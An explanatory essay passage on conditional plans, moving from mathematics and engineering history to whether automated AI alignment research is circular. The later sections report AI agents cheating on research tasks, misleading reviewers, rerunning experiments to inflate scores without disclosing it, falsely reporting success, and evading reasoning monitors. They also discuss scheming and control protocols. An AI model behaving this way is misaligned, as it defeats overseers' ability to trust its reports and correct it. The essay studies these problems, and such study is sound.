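Suppose we want to draw a circle through three points, A, B and C. If we already had its centre, it would be equally far from A and B, so it would lie on the line that crosses the middle of AB at a right angle. For the same reason, it would lie on the line that crosses the middle of BC at a right angle. We can draw both lines without knowing where the centre is, and the centre is where they meet. If A, B and C lie on one straight line, the two lines are parallel, so there is no such circle.

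The mathematician George Pólya recommended working backward from the goal to students in *How to Solve It* (1945). One of his puzzles asks how to bring exactly six quarts of water from a river with a nine-quart pail and a four-quart pail. Suppose the large pail already holds six quarts. We could have filled it and poured three quarts into the small pail, if the small pail already held one quart and had room for only three more. We can get that one quart by filling the large pail and pouring off four quarts twice.

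Odo's mice reason in the other direction. They suppose the cat is wearing the bell and work out what they would hear, but they learn nothing from this about how to put it on.

### Theorems that begin with "if"

Building on an unproved assumption can still be worthwhile if everyone remembers the assumption. The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. When *s* is greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum of 1/*n*ˢ over all positive whole numbers *n*, and mathematicians extend it to other values of *s*. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is ½.

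These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The cryptographer Sophie Schmieg explains in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) that the number of primes up to *x* is close to Li(*x*), the integral of 1/ln *t* from 2 to *x*. In 1901 the mathematician Helge von Koch proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is at most a constant times √*x* ln *x*.

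A later version of his bound allows an error of about 550 in the estimated number of primes up to a million. The actual number is 78,498, and the estimate is only about 130 too high, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page. But such agreement can mislead. According to the same page, the usual estimate is not too low for any *x* up to 10¹⁹, yet mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

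Von Koch had good reason to state his theorem conditionally. It was correct whether or not the hypothesis was true, and readers could see exactly what remained to be proved.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it had passed the checks by the next day. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the proof confirms them. Von Koch's bound had depended on the hypothesis for 125 years, and it now holds without any change to his argument.

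Other theorems assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a family of related functions. These functions describe how primes divide into groups, such as by last digit. Every prime except 2 and 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the counts for these four groups up to a million as 19,617, 19,665, 19,621 and 19,593, against an estimate of about 19,657 for each. If the generalised hypothesis is true, such counts stay close to the estimate however far we go. Alpöge's proof covers this version too, and it passed the checks described in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

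Nine days after the announcement, Axiom Math (2026) extended the method to some larger number systems in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*. These do not include all the systems that Christopher Hooley needed in 1967 for his conditional proof of a conjecture about primes, so the new result does not make his proof unconditional. Because he stated his assumption exactly, anyone can check whether a new proof covers it.

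Proving these consequences did little to prove the hypothesis. *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported in May 2026, six months before the proof, that hardly anyone was trying to prove it. Conditional theorems can therefore meet the first three conditions for a cat-belling problem. They do not meet the fourth, because the mathematicians who prove them do not act as if the hypothesis were proved. If it had been false, the theorems would have been correct but mostly useless, and mathematicians would have lost the time they spent on them.

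Mathematicians can sometimes prove a result by showing that it follows whether an unproved hypothesis is true or false. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss made a conjecture about number systems that contain the square root of a negative number. Erich Hecke proved that it follows if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, and in 1934 Hans Heilbronn proved that it also follows if the hypothesis is false. Together they proved Gauss's conjecture without settling whether the hypothesis is true.

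### Testing for primes without the hypothesis

In 1976 the American computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The test uses a pattern that every odd prime follows. To test an odd number *n*, we halve *n* − 1 until we reach an odd number *d*, then choose a positive whole number *a* smaller than *n*, called the base, and raise it to the power *d*. If *n* is prime, dividing the result by *n* leaves a remainder of 1 or *n* − 1, or else repeated squaring gives a remainder of *n* − 1 before the exponent reaches *n* − 1.

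Some numbers that are not prime also follow the pattern for some bases. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, but it passes with base 2. Halving 2,046 once gives 1,023, and 2¹⁰²³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2,047, because 2¹¹ (2,048) does too and 1,023 is a multiple of 11. However, 2,047 fails with base 3. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, every odd number *n* that is not prime fails with some base no larger than 2(ln *n*)², so it is enough to try the bases up to that limit.

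Computer scientists did not have to wait for a proof of the hypothesis. In 1980 Michael Rabin showed that, for any odd number that is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible bases reveal this. If we choose 40 bases at random, the chance that all of them miss is at most one in 4⁴⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. Rabin's test avoids the hypothesis but gives up certainty. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a reasonably fast method that is always right and needs no unproved assumption.

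The 2026 proof guaranteed that Miller's test works, fifty years after he published it. But for a 300-digit number, the test may need to try up to 2(ln *n*)² bases, or about 950,000, while Rabin's version can use 40. Schmieg concludes in Key Material that the proof changes nothing for cryptography. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sees a small benefit. In an Al Jazeera interview reprinted in Grenada Chronicle's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he points out that people already ran some fast algorithms without knowing that they worked.

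### Langley and the Wright brothers

Engineers can't protect themselves by saying that a design depends on an assumption, because an aircraft still falls if that assumption is false. Around 1900, two American teams were trying to build an aircraft that could carry a person, and they disagreed about which part was hardest.

Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had good reason to be confident after one of his unpiloted steam-powered models flew more than half a mile in 1896. He began building a much larger version with $50,000 from the War Department, and his assistant Charles Manly developed a remarkably light 52-horsepower petrol engine for it. On 7 October and 8 December 1903, a catapult on a houseboat in the Potomac launched the aircraft with Manly at the controls. It fell into the river both times, and Manly was lucky to survive.

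Langley blamed the catapult for the failure, and others have blamed the frame. Enlarging a model also makes it weaker relative to its weight. An exact copy four times as long has 16 times the wing area but 64 times the weight, so each square foot of wing has to carry four times as much. Even if the launch had gone perfectly, Manly would have had to learn to fly during the flight itself, with no good way to stop one wing from dropping.

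Wilbur and Orville Wright began with balance and steering. In a 1901 lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur listed this as one of three difficulties of flight, alongside wings and power. He thought other people had already made good progress on wings and engines, and said that once someone had solved balance and steering, "all other difficulties are of minor importance".

In 1899 the Wright brothers used a kite to test a way of twisting the wings so that one side would lift more than the other. They then built gliders. The 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, which showed that the wings were a harder problem than they had thought. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. In 1902 they made hundreds of glides with a new glider and learned to control it, and only then built an engine.

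The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower, less than a quarter as much as Langley's. On 17 December 1903, nine days after Manly's second crash, they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. They had misjudged the wings earlier, but found out from a glider that flew badly near the ground. With his method, Langley could have discovered a mistake about control only by putting a man in a powered aircraft.

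The comparison is a little unfair to Langley. He did test models, and building a light engine was a real problem when he began. Glenn Curtiss, who had a reason to try because he was fighting the Wrights over their patent, got Langley's aircraft briefly off the water in 1914, but only after altering it. Still, a pilot could learn to balance by flying a glider, and a stronger engine was no substitute for that practice.

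### The plutonium bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, began with many unsolved steps and funded work on several at once. It had two possible fuels, uranium-235 and plutonium. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory first hoped to use the same basic design for both, a gun that would fire one piece of fuel into another to start an explosive chain reaction.

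In spring 1944, Emilio Segrè's group tested the first plutonium from a reactor. It gave off far more neutrons than the tiny samples made earlier in a particle accelerator, because it contained more of another form of plutonium. These neutrons would start the chain reaction before the gun had fully joined the two pieces of plutonium, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. No practical gun could join them fast enough, so in July the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, gave up the plutonium gun.

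By then the government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reactors and factories at Hanford, Washington, to produce plutonium. Without another design, much of this money would have been wasted. But Seth Neddermeyer had proposed one in 1943, and a small group was already working on it. In his method, called implosion, explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from every side. In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory to concentrate on it.

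The new design had its own hard step, which was making the explosives squeeze the ball evenly. The scientists tested the pieces many times and then tested a whole bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. They had been unsure enough that it would work to order a steel container weighing more than 200 tons, to recover the plutonium if the bomb failed, but they became more confident and did not use it.

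The gun-type uranium bomb remained available as a fallback throughout, and the problem with plutonium did not affect it. Its designers were so confident in it that the United States dropped one on Hiroshima without testing a complete bomb. But by that summer the factories had produced only enough uranium for one such bomb, so the fallback could provide only part of what the plutonium programme was meant to.

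In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, a failure that would have left nobody to learn from it. A small test could not settle this, so the physicists had to calculate whether such a fire could spread. They concluded that it could not, because the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it.

### Apollo

President John F. Kennedy came close to describing a cat-belling plan in September 1962, when he defended his goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. He said the rocket would use new metal alloys, "some of which have not yet been invented". He had set the goal the year before, when the United States had about 15 minutes' experience of human spaceflight.

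But NASA's engineers knew which steps they had not yet solved, and they could test most of them separately. The rocket's main engine, for example, sometimes destroyed itself when its burning fuel began to pulse. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to start the pulsing, and kept changing the design until the pulsing died out quickly. The plan also needed two spacecraft to meet and join in orbit around the Moon, where a failure would strand the astronauts. In 1965 and 1966, NASA practised this near the Earth, where a crew that failed could come home. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969.

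### What a sound conditional plan needs

In each successful project, people named the hard step and worked on it early. This reduces the work wasted if the plan fails, even if it doesn't make the step easier. In the earlier ten-step plan, the hard step has a 5% chance of success. If every step takes the same amount of work and the team stops at the first failure, it will attempt about eight steps on average when the hard step comes last, and about 1.4 when it comes first. The order doesn't change the plan's chance of success, so by starting with the hard step, the team could try five or six different plans with the work that one would take if the hard step came last.

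Sometimes planners can't do the hard step first because they can't test it until other work is done. They can then look for the smallest piece of work that would make a test possible. Los Alamos could not test reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had made some, but Segrè needed only small samples from a pilot reactor, and he had his answer before the large reactors at Hanford started up.

A useful test must be able to show that the plan is wrong. Langley's unpiloted models flew successfully, but their flights could not show whether a pilot could control the full-size aircraft. The Wrights' gliders needed a pilot, so flying them did test control. Planners of missile defence have no comparable test against a large nuclear attack.

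Alternatives help only if they don't depend on the same step. The uranium gun and implosion were better backups for the plutonium gun than a stronger plutonium gun would have been, because stray neutrons did not ruin them. Both still needed a chain reaction, but Enrico Fermi's team had already started and controlled one in December 1942. The Wrights had no other route to flight, but they had less need for one because each failed glider cost them little and they could build another.

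Whether it is reasonable to begin depends most on what people will already have done when they learn that the step has failed. A mathematician whose assumption turns out to be false has published a theorem of little use. The Manhattan Project could have lost a fortune at Hanford, a risk its leaders accepted because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. If a failure can't be reversed, as when a nuclear bomb ignites the atmosphere, planners need strong evidence that it won't happen before they begin, however good the rest of the plan is.

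### The projects that failed

These cases could give too hopeful a picture, because people remember them for succeeding. Suppose 100 teams each begin a project whose hard step has a 5% chance of success. About five will succeed, and a historian who studies only those five will conclude that every team was right to begin.

Politicians have made similar arguments from past successes. In January 1971 President Richard Nixon called for a campaign to cure cancer with "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" and took people to the Moon. The American death rate from cancer kept rising for twenty years. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke, but nobody has found a general cure. The atomic and Moon projects were weak evidence that such an effort would cure cancer, which is a large group of diseases that biologists did not yet understand.

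Mathematicians have also made reasonable guesses that turned out to be false. The Mertens conjecture, from the 1890s, would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, and computers had found no exception among billions of numbers. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. Any theorem proved by assuming the conjecture would then have needed a different proof.

The features of a sound plan do not guarantee success either. From 1946 the United States tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. Engineers knew the hard step was making the reactor and the crew's radiation shield light enough to fly. They ran jet engines on a reactor's heat on the ground and flew a working reactor on an ordinary bomber to test the shielding. They never produced a practical aircraft, and Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after it had cost about $1 billion.

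Researchers would need to compare many projects with and without these features, including forgotten projects, to learn how much the features raise the chance of success. Even without that comparison, there is good reason to find out early whether the hard step can be solved, because doing so helps even when the project fails. The nuclear bomber was an expensive failure, but the Air Force had kept its ordinary bombers and was already building long-range missiles, so the country's defence never depended on it.

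## Does a plan to have AI solve alignment assume alignment is solved?

Leading AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, but none knows how to align such a system. Their main plan is automated alignment research, which means using AI systems to research how to align AI systems, including stronger ones. Critics say the plan is circular, because a company would have to align its AI researchers before it could trust their research.

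### How the plan works

Companies describe the plan in different words, but it usually has five steps:

1. Build an AI system that does research about as well as a person.
2. Make it trustworthy enough to work on alignment.
3. Run many copies of it on alignment research.
4. Check their results.
5. Use the results to align a more capable system, then repeat the process with that system as the researcher.

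*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a version of this plan in order to criticise it. In this version, Agent 0 and its human colleagues gather evidence about a slightly more capable Agent 1. They then estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, that is, not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, Agent 1 joins the work and helps to assess Agent 2.

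The hope is that each agent is only a little more capable than the last, so that assessing it is never too difficult. But the chain may be long, and one early mistake could make every later assessment unreliable, because a scheming agent that passed its assessment would help assess its successor.

### What the companies have said

OpenAI published an early form of the plan in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Its researchers wrote that nobody knew how to keep AI aligned however capable it became, and that finding a way was probably very difficult. They aimed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. They believed that checking such research was much easier than producing it, so human researchers could gradually shift to reviewing it.

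The next year, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to carry out the plan. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a vast scale. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and hoped to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it.

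OpenAI kept the plan after the team ended. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reports that it already has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the deadline it set in 2023 for solving alignment. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also from September 2026, the first of the company's three main goals includes building this researcher and working with it on alignment. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's claim that its agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do.

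Anthropic described a similar plan in August 2026, writing that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, the company might want it to align its stronger successors directly. Google DeepMind published a safety plan in 2025 that relied on AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. This is a form of scalable oversight, in which weaker judges, human or AI, supervise more capable systems.

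Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disagreed with OpenAI's 2022 plan but were glad the company had published it. Rob Bensinger, who wrote up their view that year, explained that writing a plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where other people can find problems with them. OpenAI's researchers had stated the assumption that their critics consider fatal, admitting that the least capable models that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous if nobody had aligned them properly.

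### Why critics call the plan circular

Alignment research is useful only to people who have a reason to believe it, either because they trust the researcher or because they can check the research. Nobody had to trust Claude to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer had checked every line. The plan therefore needs step 2 or step 4 to work very well, but not necessarily both. To show that the plan is circular, critics have to show that both steps run into the same difficulty.

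Trusting a model is difficult because its capability is much easier to measure than its honesty. Developers can give a model a thousand mathematics problems and count the correct answers. If they ask it a thousand questions about its intentions, an honest model and a dishonest model trying to pass the test will both give reassuring answers.

Checking the research is difficult when the AI system knows more than its judges. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Both steps then need a method for judging such a system. As Yudkowsky complains, nobody has publicly proposed one, and finding one is a large part of the research's purpose.

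Developers might try to avoid the problem by using weaker systems that people can still supervise. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weak systems could help people study what happens inside an AI model, but they doubt that this would be enough to align a superintelligence. They expect any system that could solve alignment completely to be too capable to use safely until alignment is solved.

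Another objection does not depend on why alignment is hard. A company that plans to leave alignment to AI has more or less admitted that its own researchers can't solve it in time. It is using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty, and a failure could be impossible to reverse. This is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but a weaker reason to expect it to fail, because new tools sometimes solve problems that experts have given up on.

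In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI, doubted the 2023 version of the plan because he did not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier rather than harder. He suspected that it only moved the difficulty elsewhere.

### How much alignment does the first researcher need?

Defenders of the plan reply that step 2 is much easier than aligning a superintelligence. OpenAI argued in 2022 that an AI doing alignment research needs human-level ability only in the relevant subjects, and that it can work without unrestricted access to the internet. Employers often get useful work from people they don't fully trust, by limiting what those people can do and reviewing what they produce.

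Joe Carlsmith, an American philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, defended a gradual approach in a 2025 essay. He suggested companies could first automate experimental alignment research, which people can check much as they check other experimental science. They could then use what they learned to automate the more conceptual work, which is harder to judge.

This is a good answer to the claim that step 1 or step 2 already assumes the solution. People can still follow most of what a human-level AI researcher does, so making one trustworthy doesn't pose the same difficulty as making a superintelligence trustworthy. The old mouse made this kind of progress when he thought of approaching the cat while it slept.

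But no AI system is at human level in everything. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out that AI can become very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. He writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. By the time a model is as good as an ordinary alignment researcher, it may be far better at getting past its controls than the people guarding it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

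The first AI used for alignment research doesn't need to be as well aligned as a superintelligence would, but it may need to be better aligned than a human employee. How much better depends on how fast its dangerous abilities grow compared with its usefulness for research, which developers can partly measure.

### Is checking research easier than doing it?

If alignment ideas are much quicker to check than to produce, as sudoku solutions are, people could use good ideas from a system they don't trust. OpenAI's 2022 document offers some early evidence that AI can help with the checking. In a summarising task, people found 50% more flaws on average in a model's answers when the model wrote critical comments on them.

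That result is encouraging, but it measures only the flaws people found, and in a safety assessment the number they missed matters more. Reviewers who find six flaws instead of four have improved by 50%, but they have still missed one flaw if the text contains seven and 64 if it contains seventy.

Bowkis and colleagues think the answer depends on the type of task. They call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether somebody has done it correctly, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no such standard. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge anyway, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction, so asking more people does not help much.

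They give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most 19th-century physicists believed must carry light waves. These physicists were competent and reviewed each other's work, but they gave up the idea only after an 1887 experiment failed to detect the aether and Einstein published a theory in 1905 that did not require it.

Research that makes AI more capable is mostly crisp, because researchers can train a model and see how it scores. Alignment researchers want to know how a powerful system would behave once it could do serious harm, which they usually can't measure directly. They study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the powerful system. That judgment is fuzzy, and people have had no practice making it about systems more capable than themselves.

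### What AI researchers have achieved

The best evidence for the plan comes from two studies that Anthropic published in 2026. In the first, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a small version of scalable oversight. A weak AI model had to train a stronger one on what the weak model thought were ideal answers. The weak model stood in for people, and the strong one for a system that knows more than they do.

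The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it recovered. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. The Claude agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They proposed and tested their own ideas and shared their findings on a forum. Their best method scored 0.97, but the score depended on where the researchers tried it.

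| Where the researchers tested the best method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Chat tasks, which the agents had worked on | 0.97 |
| Mathematics, which was new to the method | 0.94 |
| Coding, which was new to the method | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system | No significant improvement |

The coding result was still twice the human baseline. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Anthropic thinks the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to the limits of an early trial, which tested only one idea and used simple scoring. It also says the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, so their methods may not work with others.

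Some of the agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Another was supposed to have a model predict whether a piece of code was correct, but found that it could run the code and read off the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

The researchers could catch them partly because they had chosen an unusually well-defined problem. They already had the correct answers, so a server could score every idea. Nobody will have the correct answers when the strong model is a superintelligence and the question is how to align it, so the study is much better evidence for step 3 than for step 4.

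### Fixing ten known failures

The follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), used problems closer to those of real AI products. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and checked the model's score. They could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

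Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so any method that left even one test without improvement scored zero. If a method closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on the third, an ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be 0.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is a clear advance on the April study, where the best method failed to help a larger model.

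The comparison with people is harder to interpret because Claude's result came from a long search, while the human figure is an average of first attempts. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in alignment research, who had up to eight hours each but could not test an idea and improve it. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

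Claude's result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the optimizer's curse makes it look somewhat better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest people could choose the tests, have agents search for promising methods, and then refine those methods by hand.

The fixes may also have damaged the models' general abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly did so, but their tests could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten scores fell.

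One part of the study tested step 5 directly. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received its full training, closed 72%.

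This is impressive for a weaker model working with about 2,400 training examples. But the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. Claude Sonnet 5 was also improving its results on the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. The result shows that this approach can work when the stronger model is only slightly more capable and people already know how to measure the failures.

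A separate monitor looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer who approved its proposals. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported. The monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it might share their blind spots, and 2.4% may be too low.

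### Research without a clear score

AI agents have done worse when they had to come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two leading models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to train AI models. The researchers compared the models' results with a recent method that people had invented and that neither model had seen.

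GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers accounted for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Two newer models had probably seen the original paper during training but still did not fully match its results, so having the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores, which can make even a useless method look like an improvement. One model described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. The other model's write-up did not mention its reruns.

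The researchers found the problem by examining the work closely, on a task where it was obvious what a better score meant. This was only one task, and it involved making AI more capable. But if AI systems doing research oversell results that people can check, reviewers have good reason to worry about results that people can't check.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and models are improving quickly, but for now agents seem much better at running alignment experiments than at deciding which experiments would answer a research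 question.

### Errors that nobody notices

If AI and human researchers know they have failed to find a way to align the next system, the company can stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about research that is wrong but convincing. They argue that honest mistakes on fuzzy tasks could produce such research even if no AI researcher is scheming.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but mistakes by AI systems doing research may be harder to find. Developers train models on human approval, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put "scheming test" in the name of a file that the model under test can read, which would reveal the test to the model. Later, the research may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

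Combining the evidence is difficult even if every result is sound. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the next system is scheming. Its AI researchers then produce ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If the ten results are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

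But if all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one. In the extreme case, the odds against scheming are only 2 to 1, which means a 33% chance of scheming. The same ten papers can justify deploying the system with confidence or clearly rule out deployment, depending on how much they have in common. Papers by copies of one model may share a great deal, including faults nobody knows about.

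Bowkis and colleagues ran no experiment, and their argument doesn't show how often such errors would occur. But the figures they collect on current models are concerning. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. If alignment is nearly as hard as Yudkowsky believes, a company that tells its AI systems to solve it may also be giving them an impossible task.

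The paper leaves open that the plan could work, and describes two ways to get reliable work on fuzzy tasks. Developers could train models on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope that the good performance carries over. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it. The first approach needs a way to predict when performance carries over, and the second still needs somebody to combine the easier judgements.

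The charge of circularity is therefore partly right. A company can start using AI researchers before it has solved alignment, and they are already useful where a test can score their work. But to rely on them for the whole problem, it needs a way to check their fuzzy work, and nobody has demonstrated one yet. Most of the difficulty is in step 4, and it grows each time the company repeats the process with a more capable system.

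### Can developers fix problems as they appear?

Some people think developers don't need a complete solution in advance, because they can fix each problem when it arises. Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, has compared AI safety with aviation safety. Flying became very safe without a full theory of how aircraft fail. Investigators study each crash, then manufacturers and regulators make changes, as they did with the 737 MAX.

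People can learn from a failure when they notice it, can limit the damage and have time to correct the cause. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators were alive to study what went wrong, the other aircraft stayed on the ground, and engineers had as long as they needed to change the software. A superintelligence pursuing its own goals might hide the failure and might not let anyone correct it afterwards.

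In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that developers have to get alignment right the first time it becomes critical, but denied that this prevents them from learning from experiments and failures before then. Aviation partly supports his view, since engineers learn a lot from wind tunnels and test flights before a plane carries passengers.

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, made a related proposal in 2025 for the first human-level systems. Developers would set up many different ways of catching misalignment, and whenever one detected a problem, they would change the training and try again. He compared this to using bumpers to keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would not need to get the training exactly right as long as the checks worked.

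The proposal is sensible for systems whose failures people can still catch, and the August study suggests that using AI agents as researchers could speed up the corrections. But Chen and colleagues point out in the study that their agents could not work on a failure without a test for it, and that some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written one. Others may appear only after a model has worked for several days, so finding and fixing them will take longer. Capability could then improve faster than alignment because capability tests are quicker.

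Developers may also be losing one of their best ways of noticing problems. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI reads this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

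This makes some corrections risky. If developers punish a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, they may teach it to stop cheating or only to stop mentioning it, and monitoring its reasoning would not reveal which. Engineers who repair an aircraft part rarely face this problem, because the part doesn't learn to pass inspections.

### Are the companies acting as if alignment were solved?

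A company can pursue automated alignment research without having a cat-belling plan. It could treat the research as a conditional plan by saying openly that it does not yet know how to check the results and stating what it will do if it never learns how. OpenAI's documents meet the first requirement fairly well. The 2022 document lists ways the approach might fail, and Pachocki writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

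They are less definite about the second. Pachocki says confidence in safety has to limit how fast developers build more capable systems, and that OpenAI will hold back on its own if necessary. He also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. But he does not say what evidence would make OpenAI stop, and the company has set a date for its automated researcher. Without a clear test for alignment, it could easily go ahead by default.

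Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, stressing that these are rough personal estimates. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could still reduce it significantly, partly by slowing down when necessary and by giving outsiders evidence they can check.

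## Do debate and mathematical proof remove the hard step of checking an AI?

Some research is too difficult for people to check reliably. Two proposals would give them something easier to check. In one, AI systems argue about the research in front of a human judge. In the other, an AI system must supply a mathematical proof that its proposed action is safe, and a simple program checks the proof. Either could bypass this difficulty or only move it, depending on what people would still have to judge.

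### How a debate would work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave more true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win.

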